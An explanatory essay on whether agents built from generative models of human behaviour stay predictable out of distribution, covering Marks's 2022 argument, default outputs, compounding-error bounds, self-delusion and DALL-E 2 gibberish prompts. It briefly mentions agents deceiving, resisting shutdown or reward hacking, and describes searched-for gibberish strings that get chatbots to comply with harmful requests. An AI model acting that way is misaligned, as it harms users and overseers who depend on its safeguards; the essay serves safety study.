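# Do generative-model agents stay predictable when their inputs shift out of distribution?

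## The question and the argument that raised it

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce new pictures, text or other data resembling the examples they learned from. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, for example, draws a picture to fit a caption, and its GPT-3 continues a piece of text. When people gave these models gibberish, they still produced normal-looking pictures and text. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks (2022) took this as a clue to how an agent, meaning a program that takes actions, would behave if it were built from a generative model and met something its training had not covered. He suggested that such an agent might do its job badly but would "at least behave predictably and safely".

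Whether agents stay predictable out of distribution matters because no training set covers everything an agent will meet in use. Owners can plan around failures they can foresee, but if an agent fails in strange ways outside its training data, good behaviour in testing is a much poorer guide to how it will behave once deployed.

### Generative models and the agents made from them

A generative model learns a probability distribution from its training data and draws samples from it. Users usually want a particular kind of sample, so they supply a condition that restricts sampling to part of the distribution. For GPT-3, the condition is the text so far, and the model samples from texts that begin that way. For DALL-E 2, the condition is a caption, and the model samples from pictures that people would give that caption.

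The model approximates p(x | c), the probability of an output x given a condition c, which by definition equals p(x, c) / p(c). If c is a gibberish caption that nobody ever wrote, p(c) is close to zero and the training data give almost no guide to what the ratio should be. The network still returns a picture, but which picture depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned. An input is *out of distribution* if the process behind the training data would produce it rarely or never. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs seen in training and those seen in use.

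The same machinery can produce actions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, showed how to do this for video games and simulated robots, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3. The usual way to train a game-playing program is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries things and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to reward. Chen and colleagues instead treated a recorded game as if it were a sentence. Each time step t contributes three tokens, the units that the network takes in: the state s_t, which is roughly what is on the screen; the action a_t that the player took; and the "return-to-go" R̂_t, which is the total reward still to come between that step and the end. The record of a game of T steps then becomes

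R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

and the network learns to predict each action from the tokens before it, much as GPT-3 predicts the next word.

To make the network play, the user sets a target return. The network generates an action, the game produces a new state and perhaps some reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the target before the network generates its next action. If the target is 100 points and breaking a brick earns 7, the network conditions its next action on a target of 93.

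A small experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates how much the condition affects performance. A character passes through three rooms and wins by reaching a door in the last one, but only if it picked up a key in the first. The training data were 10,000 games of random moves, with no expert play to copy. Random play wins 3.1% of the time, and a network that copied the recorded moves with no return token won 1.6%. The decision transformer, conditioned on winning, won 94.6%. The condition led it to imitate the games that random moves had happened to win, and a network that copied only those games did about as well, at 95.1%.

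Chen and colleagues took the Atari data for their decision transformer from another program's attempts to learn the games, although Marks describes the typical training data as human play. Marks's argument requires human data because it relies on habits that people have and that a half-trained program may lack. So a *generative-model agent* here means an agent that samples its actions from a generative model of human behaviour, often conditioned on an instruction or on a high reward. *Imitator* is a broader term for any model trained only to reproduce a demonstrator's actions.

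### The cat, the vase and the gibberish

Marks starts from the problem of getting a computer to draw a cat. One approach uses an image classifier, a network that scores how strongly a picture belongs to a category. The computer takes any image and adjusts its pixels until the "cat" score is as high as possible. The result is a mess of whiskers, ears and fur rather than a cat. The search ranges over all possible images and ends at one quite unlike any photograph, where a high score no longer means that the picture looks like a cat. A generative model conditioned on the caption "cat" produces an ordinary cat, because it samples from the sort of pictures that exist.

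He then applies this to agents. An agent that optimises the world for a numerical goal may produce a very weird world that scores well, like the picture that the classifier scored highest for "cat". People would prefer a normal-looking world that also scores well. That suggests training a generative model on the ways humans complete a task, then sampling from it conditional on high reward.

Marks illustrates this advantage with a vase. Suppose the human demonstrators never knock over a vase, because they know that nobody likes broken vases, and the scoring rule does not mention vases. A program that learns by trial and error may smash a few before it learns what its movements do, and it may keep smashing them if that happens to save time. An imitator learns from records, so it does not need to experiment in the room. Even when conditioned on a high score, it is unlikely to knock over the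 vase, because that is so rare in the records. Marks expected the same protection against other undesirable behaviour that scores well, such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

From this, Marks expected such agents to show fewer novel behaviours of any kind, including deception, resistance to being switched off, and brilliant new ways to play Breakout. An agent trained on human records should perform at most about as well as the best human. This limit isn't strict, since in the game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues could ask for a higher return than any in the data and sometimes get it. Marks wanted to raise the limit with the method of *Online Decision Transformer* (2022), which adds an agent's own attempts to its training data. He granted that an agent trained this way for long enough might come to treat vase-breaking as normal, and he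 and a commenter disagreed about how fast that could happen.

The first objection Marks lists to his own argument is that training makes a model's outputs resemble human behaviour on the inputs that occur in training, but does not directly constrain its outputs on other inputs. Novel inputs might therefore produce novel outputs and leave the vase unprotected in circumstances nobody had checked. Marks replied with the observation about DALL-E 2 and GPT-3, which he called "weak evidence". He described the whole discussion of safety as something between a sketch of an argument and an attempt to justify an intuition.

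One commenter returned to the vase example. Demonstrators who avoid the vase also avoid the space around it, so the records contain no examples of how to behave there. An imitator that strays close by accident has no guidance and may do something wild. Marks agreed that distribution shift was still an issue. Another commenter pointed out that a series of actions that are each quite human can add up to behavior no human would show. Both problems can arise even if the agent has no bad aims. An ordinary-looking picture drawn from a gibberish caption does little to answer either objection, because errors can't build up over a series of actions when the model draws only one picture.

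Marks went on to propose experiments that track an agent as it continues training on its own attempts, for instance to see whether it discovers a known trick for unlimited points in the game Qbert. These would not have settled the question, because none of them changes the inputs of an imitator that has finished training. A third commenter came closer by proposing to add new exploits to the game NetHack and see whether an agent finds them.

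### Predictable, competent, safe

The sentence about gibberish involves three properties that are easy to confuse. Behaviour is *predictable* if an observer can say, before running the model on the new input, what kinds of behaviour will occur and how often. It is *competent* if it effectively brings about some result, whether or not anyone wanted it. It is *safe* if it does no serious harm in the situation where it occurs.

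Suppose a kitchen robot has learned from recordings of people cooking and tidying, and its speech recognition fails, so that it receives the instruction "xxx". It might swing its arm into a pan of boiling water every time. An observer who knows the robot can predict this perfectly, but the movement achieves nothing and scalds anyone standing there. The robot might instead smoothly carry out one of its chores, with no way for the observer to know which, and this time light the burner under a tea towel. That is competent, but neither predictable nor safe. Or the arm might twitch in a new way each time, well out of reach of everything, which is safe but neither predictable nor competent.

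Now suppose the robot lights the burner whenever it hears nonsense. Its behaviour is predictable and competent, but whether it is safe depends on whether anything is lying on the burner. The robot moves the same way in both cases, so nobody can judge safety from its behaviour alone. A less competent robot would start fewer fires because it would fail to light the burner more often. Garbled instructions are also realistic. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, list several ways a real robot could receive one, including a dropped speech-recognition result and an unrelated sentence from a nearby conversation.

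Predicting how often an outcome will occur is also different from predicting a single outcome. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare daily weather with seasonal averages, which are much easier to forecast, to explain how a model's overall error can fall smoothly with size while a particular skill appears abruptly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the version with 175 billion got 80% right. The comparison also applies to repeated runs of one model. If an observer can say in advance that the robot will light the burner on about 30 of 100 garbled instructions, its behaviour is predictable in the sense defined above, even though nobody can predict what it will do on the next one. That is good enough when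 the risk is spilled flour, but it may not be when the risk is a fire, since even one fire is too many and an outcome that occurs once in ten thousand runs will probably not turn up in a test of a hundred.

The standard for "predictable" would be too easy to satisfy without two further conditions. First, the forecast has to come before the behavior. A tally of what the robot did on hearing "xxx" is only a description until it proves right for some other string. Second, the kinds of outcome have to be narrow enough for the forecast to be useful. "The robot will do something that people do in kitchens" will nearly always come true, but it covers both wiping the counter and lighting the burner.

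### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

Marks draws a conclusion about "novel situations" from evidence about "gibberish" and "nonsense". Those terms can refer to at least four different things, and there is no reason to expect a model to respond to them all in the same way.

A *meaningless string* is a prompt of random or invented characters. It carries little or no usable information, so the model shows its *default behaviour*, which is what it does when the input doesn't specify what to do. Jang and colleagues gave simulated kitchen robots the string "xxx" and, for comparison, an empty instruction and the request "do something".

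A *nonsense question* is grammatical but has no sensible answer, such as "Which corner of Tuesday weighs the most?" Its words and form are familiar, and the form calls for a certain type of answer, so a model may respond as though the question were sound. Jang and colleagues also tested the equivalent for robots, which is a command that names an absent object or an impossible action.

*Optimised gibberish* can look just like a meaningless string, but a computer has found it by searching through a great many strings for one that produces a chosen output. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, discuss strings of this kind that get chatbots to comply with harmful requests, and suggest that the strings exploit something like a software bug. Harmless results from a thousand random strings do not rule out such a string, because the search is designed to find exceptions.

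The remaining kind is the *meaningful but new situation*, such as a toddler asleep on the kitchen floor when every recording shows only adults. The input is full of information, and every part of it may be familiar, but the combination is new. The model need not fall back on a default; it can act on what is there, and may act on the wrong part. The space beside the vase is one example, and most of the unfamiliar inputs that a working agent meets are probably of this kind too. Marks was mostly worried about these situations, but his evidence came from meaningless strings and nonsense questions, and the step from that evidence to these situations is the least secure one in his reply.

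### Imitators and today's agents

Some current systems are still imitators, such as the robot policies that Jang and colleagues tested, which learned to pair each camera image and instruction with an action that a demonstrator took. By contrast, developers of the leading language-model agents of 2026 first pre-train a generative model of text and other data, then use *post-training* to turn it into an assistant or agent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), post-training includes reinforcement learning that rewards outputs people prefer and correct answers in areas such as mathematics and programming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" after pre-training, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits reinforcement learning alongside pre-training and alignment work. In the project that *The Hidden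 Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured, reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million hours of processor time, or 17% of all computation apart from the offline generation of data.

Marks's argument from 2022 does not cover agents with this history. He considered taking an imitator and training it further for reward by a standard method, and thought that this "would probably ruin" the safety advantages. He was more hopeful about gentler ways of seeking reward, and preferred to condition the agent on doing about as well as the top few per cent of past attempts. Tilting the imitator's choices towards reward by an exponential factor made him more nervous, and the arithmetic bears him out. Write π₀(τ) for the probability that the imitator produces a whole course of action τ, and R(τ) for the reward that τ earns. The tilted agent picks τ with probability proportional to

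π₀(τ) · exp(R(τ)).

Suppose the imitator would break the vase once in a million runs, and breaking it earns 20 more units of reward than anything else. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, the tilted agent breaks the vase more than 99% of the time.

That formula also connects imitation with reward training. Marks explains in an appendix that the tilted agent is exactly the one that maximises expected reward minus the KL divergence from π₀. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution departs from another, and developers use it as a penalty to keep a trained agent near its starting point. In the ideal case, then, reward training with this penalty only reweights what the imitator might have done anyway. But as the vase example shows, a large reward can make an action likely even if the imitator would rarely have taken it.

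Four years later, Marks and colleagues think that much of the imitator survives post-training, because a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training and post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, findings about pure imitators would partly apply to post-trained models. They are unsure how complete this account is. They had not noticed it becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they find it plausible that it could become much less useful as training continues to grow. A normal-looking answer from GPT-3 is therefore direct evidence about text predictors, but it is evidence about a 2026 agent only to the extent that this account is correct.

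## What theory predicts when an imitator leaves its training data

Training does not directly determine what an imitator does on unfamiliar inputs, but theory gives some guidance. Work on single predictions suggests that a network falls back on a default output when its input is strange enough, and that an observer could often calculate this output in advance. Work on sequences of actions is less encouraging, because small errors can lead an imitator into situations its training data does not cover.

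### The best guess without seeing the input

Machine-learning researchers have commonly expected neural networks to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and to give wrong answers with high confidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern. They compared each network's outputs with its *optimal constant solution*, the one answer that would do best on the training data if the network had to give the same answer to every input. Suppose there are N training examples with correct answers y₁ to y_N, and a loss function L that measures how bad an answer f is. The optimal constant solution is then

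f* = arg min_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ),

which means the f with the lowest average loss. The inputs do not appear in the formula.

The form of f* depends on the loss. A classifier usually learns with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises it for giving the right label a low probability. Its f* is the share of each label in the training data, so if 70% of the training pictures show cats, the best blind guess for any picture is a 70% probability of cat. For a network that predicts a number and learns with squared error, f* is the average of the training answers.

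Kang and colleagues proposed that outputs move towards f* as inputs become less familiar. They tested this on eight datasets, including photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews, with three loss functions. In some tests the unfamiliar inputs were natural, such as sketches of objects that appeared only as photographs in the training data. In others they added blur or noise. To score unfamiliarity, they trained a separate small classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. The score is 0.5 when the classifier can't distinguish them and 1 when it always can.

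Outputs generally moved closer to f* as the score rose. The reviews are weaker evidence than the rest, because Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. Models' outputs tend to be less confident on inputs they misclassify, so this selection alone could bring the outputs closer to f*.

The proposed mechanism starts inside a single layer of the network, which multiplies an incoming signal φ(x) by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant b called the bias, and passes the result on. After training, the weights respond strongly to a fairly small set of patterns, those that training inputs tend to produce. An unfamiliar input produces signals that lie partly outside this set, so Wφ(x) is smaller than usual, and this shrinkage grows through the later layers. By the end, the output depends mostly on the biases, which on their own produce an output close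 to f*. Kang and colleagues measured both effects in small networks and found similar trends in a larger one trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

They also reported exceptions. When they altered pictures of handwritten digits with a method designed to cause errors, the outputs moved away from f* and the internal signals grew. One likely reason is that the method pushes the picture towards patterns that the weights respond to strongly. Optimised gibberish is produced by the same sort of method, so reversion to a default offers little protection against it.

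The other exception, which involved no search, was a network that estimated people's ages from their faces. Its estimates reverted towards f* when the pictures were blurred, but rose away from f* when the pictures had speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore happen to contain a feature that triggers a strong response. Random characters may rarely do so, but a meaningful new situation, such as the toddler asleep on the kitchen floor, contains many familiar features that could trigger one.

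### What the default is worth

Whether a default is cautious depends on the options and rewards in training. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with photographs from ten equally common classes. An agent earns 1 for the right label, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. Without seeing the picture, it would pick the right label one time in ten, so a blind guess is worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5.

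Abstaining earns a reward of 0, so a network that learns to predict the reward of each choice should abstain when its predictions revert to their averages. It did abstain more often as the pictures got noisier. An ordinary classifier learns only which label is right, and "abstain" is never the right label. It defaults to spreading its probability over the ten classes, so it keeps guessing no matter how strange the picture is. Both agents earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, so testing only on those would not have revealed the difference.

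Most imitators are closer to the ordinary classifier. They learn which action the demonstrator took, so their best guess when the input is uninformative reflects how often each action occurs in the training data. If the demonstrators never asked what an instruction meant, the default has to be an action rather than a question, and imitation-trained robots do act on empty instructions.

The imitator's default also depends on the training loss. Suppose half the demonstrators walked to the left of the vase and half to the right. An imitator that learned these probabilities would default to one side or the other. An imitator trained with squared error would default to the average of the two paths and walk into the vase. An observer could predict either outcome from the records, but only the first avoids the vase. This favours generative models, which learn the distribution of actions and not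 just its average.

The networks in these experiments were small by current standards, and they were classifiers and regressors, which predict numbers. It is a conjecture that large generative models behave the same way, and it isn't obvious what "the same way" would mean for them. GPT-3 writes one token at a time. If every token reverted to f*, the model would draw each one from the overall frequencies in its training text and produce a jumble of commas and common words. Similarly, if DALL-E 2 reverted to the average of its training pictures, it would produce a blur. The normal-looking outputs that Marks mentioned suggest a different default, in which the useless prompt has no effect but the parts of the output are still consistent with one another. Without a useful prompt, the best prediction for a whole output is the overall distribution of whole outputs, and samples from that distribution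 look normal. But the experiments on classifiers and regressors don't show that generative models revert to it.

A later experiment came closer to language-model agents. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on quiz questions and tested it on questions about facts it did not know. The model's default answers to these came from the unfamiliar questions in its finetuning data. In one version, the correct answers to familiar finetuning questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C.

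In another version, the researchers labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions. A third model trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but the researchers had not matched those labels to the unfamiliar questions. This model gave the reply about equally often whether or not it could answer correctly.

Reward training produced the same pattern. The researchers gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. With four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained when abstaining had no penalty. Developers can therefore choose how the model responds to such questions by default, at least in this setting.

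The setting is narrow, though, because all the test questions were well formed and resembled the training questions in style. The same paper reports that models tend to give nonsensical replies to prompts unlike anything in the further training, and such replies are hardly a default that can be calculated.

Some networks don't settle on any default. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, fitted small networks to simple curves such as a sine wave, then tested them far outside the training range. A plain network continued in a straight line from the edge of the data, so its output grew without limit. Adding a single layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, made the output level off. They also proved that in infinitely wide networks, one layer normalisation keeps the expected output bounded however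 far the input is from the training data, whereas some training sets make a plain network's output grow without limit.

Layer normalisation makes runaway outputs less of a worry for transformers like GPT-3, but a limit on the size of an output is a much weaker guarantee than a known default. For example, the kitchen robot's arm could swing into the pan of boiling water even if every command it received was within the normal range.

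*Exactness at Inference* (2026) reconciles the two patterns. Outside its training data, a network either extends its last trend or returns something like the training average, depending on its architecture and inputs. In neither case has it learned the rule that produced the data. The paper adds that the average is in one respect more dangerous, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion than one that is obviously diverging. Normal-looking output from a generative model could pose the same danger. Someone will probably switch off a robot that flails at a garbled instruction, but may not notice in time that a robot moving calmly is doing the wrong chore.

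### How small mistakes compound

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its errors are harder to contain than a classifier's. If a model that learned to drive by imitation drifts towards the edge of the road, it has few training examples to follow there, so it is more likely to steer badly and drift further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. Suppose a task has T steps and each step can cost between 0 and 1. In situations that the demonstrator visits, the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε. If J is the expected total cost, then

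J(imitator) ≤ J(demonstrator) + εT².

One factor of T is there because the imitator has T chances to make its first mistake. The other is there because, after that mistake, it may be somewhere the demonstrator never went and get every remaining step wrong. If the demonstrator can correct the imitator during training, the extra cost can fall to about εT. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bounds are

- without correction, 0.001 × 100² = 10
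- with correction, 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

An imitator that is right 99.9% of the time on the demonstrator's path may therefore have an expected extra cost of up to 10 over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, εT² is 1,000, but this bound tells us nothing new because the total cost cannot exceed 1,000.

Some tasks come close to this bound. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use must rely on its own previous prediction. Their formula for this task gives about 4.7 expected mistakes with the same ε and T.

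Ross and colleagues propose a correction method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. An imitator trained on demonstrations attempts the task, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken there. The imitator retrains with these examples added to its data, and the cycle repeats. The data gradually cover the situations the imitator actually reaches, including the edge of the road.

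The full bound with correction is uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The figure of 0.1 assumes that u is 1. Drifting within a lane has a small u because a good driver can steer back. Setting fire to the tea towel can have a u as large as T, because even a good cook can't undo the damage, and the bound then returns to 10. Correction therefore helps least with irreversible mistakes, which matter most for safety. Using the same ε for both bounds also favours correction a little, because with correction ε is the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches, which may be harder to keep low.

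### When the quadratic cost disappears

The T² bound suggested that learning from recordings alone was a poor way to train an agent for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic dependence on T disappears under four conditions. The imitator must learn by the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, which is −log p when the imitator gave probability p to the demonstrator's action. The model must be able to represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, and it must use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. The demonstrator must be deterministic, always acting the same way in the same situation.

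The imitator's expected shortfall is then at most of order R·log|Π| / n, where n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) that the model could represent, and R is the most that a whole run can gain or lose. If R is fixed, this bound doesn't depend on the length of the task. If a run can lose 1 at every step, R equals the number of steps, T, and the bound grows only in proportion to T.

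The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the imitator departs from the demonstrator at least once in a run. Both pass through the same situations until the first departure, so ρ is the same whichever of them is choosing the actions. It therefore doesn't matter that the recordings show only the demonstrator's path. The expected loss is at most R × ρ.

This is consistent with the older bound. If an imitator has an independent 0.001 chance of error at each of a hundred steps, ρ is about 0.095 and the loss could be as high as 9.5. If training brings ρ for the whole run down to 0.001, the loss is at most 0.1. Foster and colleagues proved that the logarithmic loss controls ρ directly. But their proof doesn't analyse what the imitator does after a departure; it assumes the worst case, a loss of the full R. The result shows that an imitator can leave the demonstrator's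 path less often than researchers had feared, but it gives no reason to expect good behaviour afterwards.

Two of the conditions are also hard to meet with human data. People are not deterministic, and Foster and colleagues proved that for variable demonstrators the number of recordings needed can still grow with T² when every step counts toward the score, even if the demonstrator is available to make corrections. The model must also be able to represent the demonstrator exactly. In their experiments the demonstrators were neural networks and each imitator had the same architecture as its demonstrator, which nobody can arrange with people. Longer runs did not make the imitator noticeably worse at making a simulated stick figure walk or at playing the Atari game Beamrider. Errors did grow with length on a language task that required closing open brackets in the right order, where longer sequences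 needed a more complex network.

A later paper by Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examines what happens when the model can't represent the demonstrator. Language models are probably in this position, since no model of limited size captures everything that people write. Suppose the best available model has a squared error of ε² over whole sequences of T tokens, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. Training by next-token prediction can lead to a different model, with a squared error of order Tε². Any training objective that adds up separate losses for each token has the same weakness in the worst case. Another way of learning could in principle remove this growth with length, but Rohatgi and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can do so for a simplified class of language models,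 given a standard assumption from cryptography.

Robots face a further problem because their actions are continuous. A robot imitating a person will never move its arm by exactly the same amount, whereas a language model can choose exactly the same word. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error that grows by 10% at each step is almost 14,000 times as large after a hundred steps.

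The result holds even for stable systems, in which the effects of a small push die away on their own. The recordings are consistent with two possible systems. Doing nothing would keep either one stable but would copy the demonstrator poorly. Any smooth rule that copies the demonstrator well makes one of the two systems unstable. In a simulation of such a case, sending no commands or random ones led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

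This theorem covers imitators whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and are either deterministic or subject to the same random noise everywhere. Generative models can do better. In the simulation, a diffusion policy, which generates actions much as image models generate pictures, had smaller errors than a simple imitator, and committing to four or eight actions at a time reduced the errors further. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can also prevent the exponential growth. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system itself is unstable, no method of learning from recordings alone can rule out that growth.

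### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

Compounding error comes from imperfect copying, but *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a fault that would remain even if a model predicted its demonstrator perfectly. It arises when the demonstrator knew something that is missing from the recordings.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize, so every opened box in the recordings contains a prize. The recordings show the choice and the result but not the demonstrator's knowledge. A model trained on them correctly predicts that whichever box the demonstrator opens will contain the prize.

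Now the model chooses for itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it opens either box with probability ½. Yet as soon as it has picked box 1, it calculates

P(prize | box 1) = 1,

because in the data that choice always came from someone who knew. The correct calculation is

P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½.

The "do" comes from the mathematics of causation. It marks an action as imposed from outside, so the action carries no information about what came before it. Ortega and colleagues use the term *self-delusion* for the error of treating one's own action as evidence about what came before. For example, a cook might always reach for the left-hand canister because she remembers filling it with sugar. A robot that imitates her without knowing this could pick a canister at random and then act as if it must contain sugar.

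Over a longer task, the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model happens to play machine 3. If it treats that play as the demonstrator's choice, its odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, rise by a factor of six. If the machine then fails to pay, those odds fall by a factor of three, so they are still twice what they were before the model played.

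In three runs of twenty plays each, the model settled on the best machine once and mostly played a wrong one in the other two. In one of those two, it played machine 3 nineteen times and won five plays. When the researchers treated the model's own plays as interventions in the calculation, it explored more and came to favour the best machine in all three runs. An observer who knew the setup could work out how often the model would get stuck, but not on which machine.

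Language models can make the same error with their own words. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who named an author in the training data usually had good reason to, so once the name is in the text, the model goes on to write as though Maxwell were known to be the author. More data of the same kind or a larger model would not help, because the model is already predicting the data correctly.

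Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger addresses a different problem, since its advantage fades as the imitator's predictions become exact. They propose a training method in which a demonstrator who knows the hidden facts says what the right action would have been after each of the model's own choices. Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough in general. They expect the demonstrator's hidden knowledge to have a negligible effect where the observations reveal most of it, which is presumably true of many everyday tasks.

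Self-delusion also affects agents that condition on a high reward, as Marks proposed. When the user sets a high target, the model treats the target as evidence that it is in a situation where people scored well. Douglas and colleagues illustrate a related problem, which they call predictor-policy incoherence, with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, opening with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses.

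Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. Half of them open with a heart and half of those win, which is a quarter of all games. The only other way to win is to play three diamonds, which happens in one game in eight. Two thirds of the winners therefore opened with a heart, and a model conditioned on winning will do so two thirds of the time. Yet after opening with a diamond, the model would always play the other two and win. So it chooses its opening as though a much weaker player, one who chooses at random, were going to finish the game.

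Conditioning still helps, since the model wins two thirds of its games, while the random players win three eighths. Repeatedly retraining it on its own games, again conditioned on winning, raises the share of opening diamonds from a third to a half, then to two thirds, then to four fifths. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this retraining removes self-delusion and reduces the incoherence, and tests with decision transformers in simple games supported this. However, the agent may drift away from the habits of its human demonstrators, as Marks had granted.

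### What the theory leaves open about safety

None of these results measures harm. The optimal constant solution minimises the average training loss, so a default action is one that was common or average in the recorded circumstances, and it may do harm in others.

Reversion to a default can cause compounding error. Most recorded driving is nearly straight, so an imitator that reverts to its default at an unfamiliar bend will steer nearly straight and leave the road. Kang and colleagues left imitation learning and multi-step tasks to future research, so their experiments don't show how often this would happen.

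The bounds on compounding error limit how much worse an imitator does than its demonstrator on average. They don't show whether the demonstrator was safe, or how the imitator's extra mistakes are spread across runs. An average of 0.1 extra mistakes per hundred-step run could mean one harmless slip in every ten runs, or one run in a thousand that goes wrong at every step.

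## Image models given meaningless prompts

The experiments on defaults used classifiers and other small predictors, so they don't show what a large generative model does when its prompt is meaningless. This is easy to test with text-to-image models, because anyone can type in gibberish and look at the resulting image. Marks relied partly on such observations.

### From an unknown string to a picture

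A text-to-image model has no step for rejecting words absent from its training data. Software first cuts the prompt into fragments from a fixed list. According to The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language*, DALL-E 2 uses byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and builds the list by repeatedly joining the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. Common words end up as one fragment and rare words as several. An invented word such as "flurbington" might become "fl", "urb" and "ington", all of which occur in real words.

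CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, then turns the fragments into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Captions with similar meanings get nearby positions. Gibberish gets a position too, because CLIP has no output that means "meaningless", and that position will be closer to some real captions than to others.

The picture itself comes from a diffusion model. To train one, developers take a real picture x and spoil it with random noise to some degree t:

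x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise

The number ᾱ_t falls from 1, which leaves the picture untouched, to 0, which leaves only noise. The network learns to estimate how to remove the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise each time.

DALL-E 2 also uses classifier-free guidance, a method that strengthens the effect of the caption. During training the program sometimes leaves the caption out, so the network learns to restore pictures without one as well. When drawing, the program calculates two corrections at each step, d_c with the caption and d_0 without it, and applies

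d_0 + w(d_c − d_0),

where w is usually greater than 1. The first term pulls the noise towards pictures in general, and the second pushes it towards the kind of picture that the caption describes.

This explains most of why the pictures look normal. Every training example ended in a real picture, so removing noise leads towards something picture-like whatever the prompt is. If a string had no effect, d_c would equal d_0 and the result would be a sample from pictures in general. That default seemed plausible for generative models in theory, and this network was trained directly to produce it. But gibberish has a different position on the map from a blank caption, so it still pushes the picture in some direction, and in 2022 people disagreed about which.

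### Birds, bugs and farmers

When a prompt called for writing in the picture, DALL-E 2 usually drew letters that made no words. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, used some of this writing as new prompts. For example, they requested "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", then entered the garbled subtitles as a prompt. They had access only to the model's pictures, not its internals.

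| Prompt | What DALL-E 2 drew |
|---|---|
| Vicootes | dishes with vegetables |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | birds, and sometimes flying insects when the prompt also named a style |
| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | bugs and pests in about half the pictures, mostly other animals in the rest |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | birds eating bugs, in some of the pictures |
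| Wa ch zod ahaakes rea. | seafood |

The last string came from a picture of two whales talking about food. Daras and Dimakis suggested that DALL-E 2 had a hidden vocabulary, and that the text in its pictures sometimes matched their subject. On this reading, the farmers were talking about birds getting at their vegetables.

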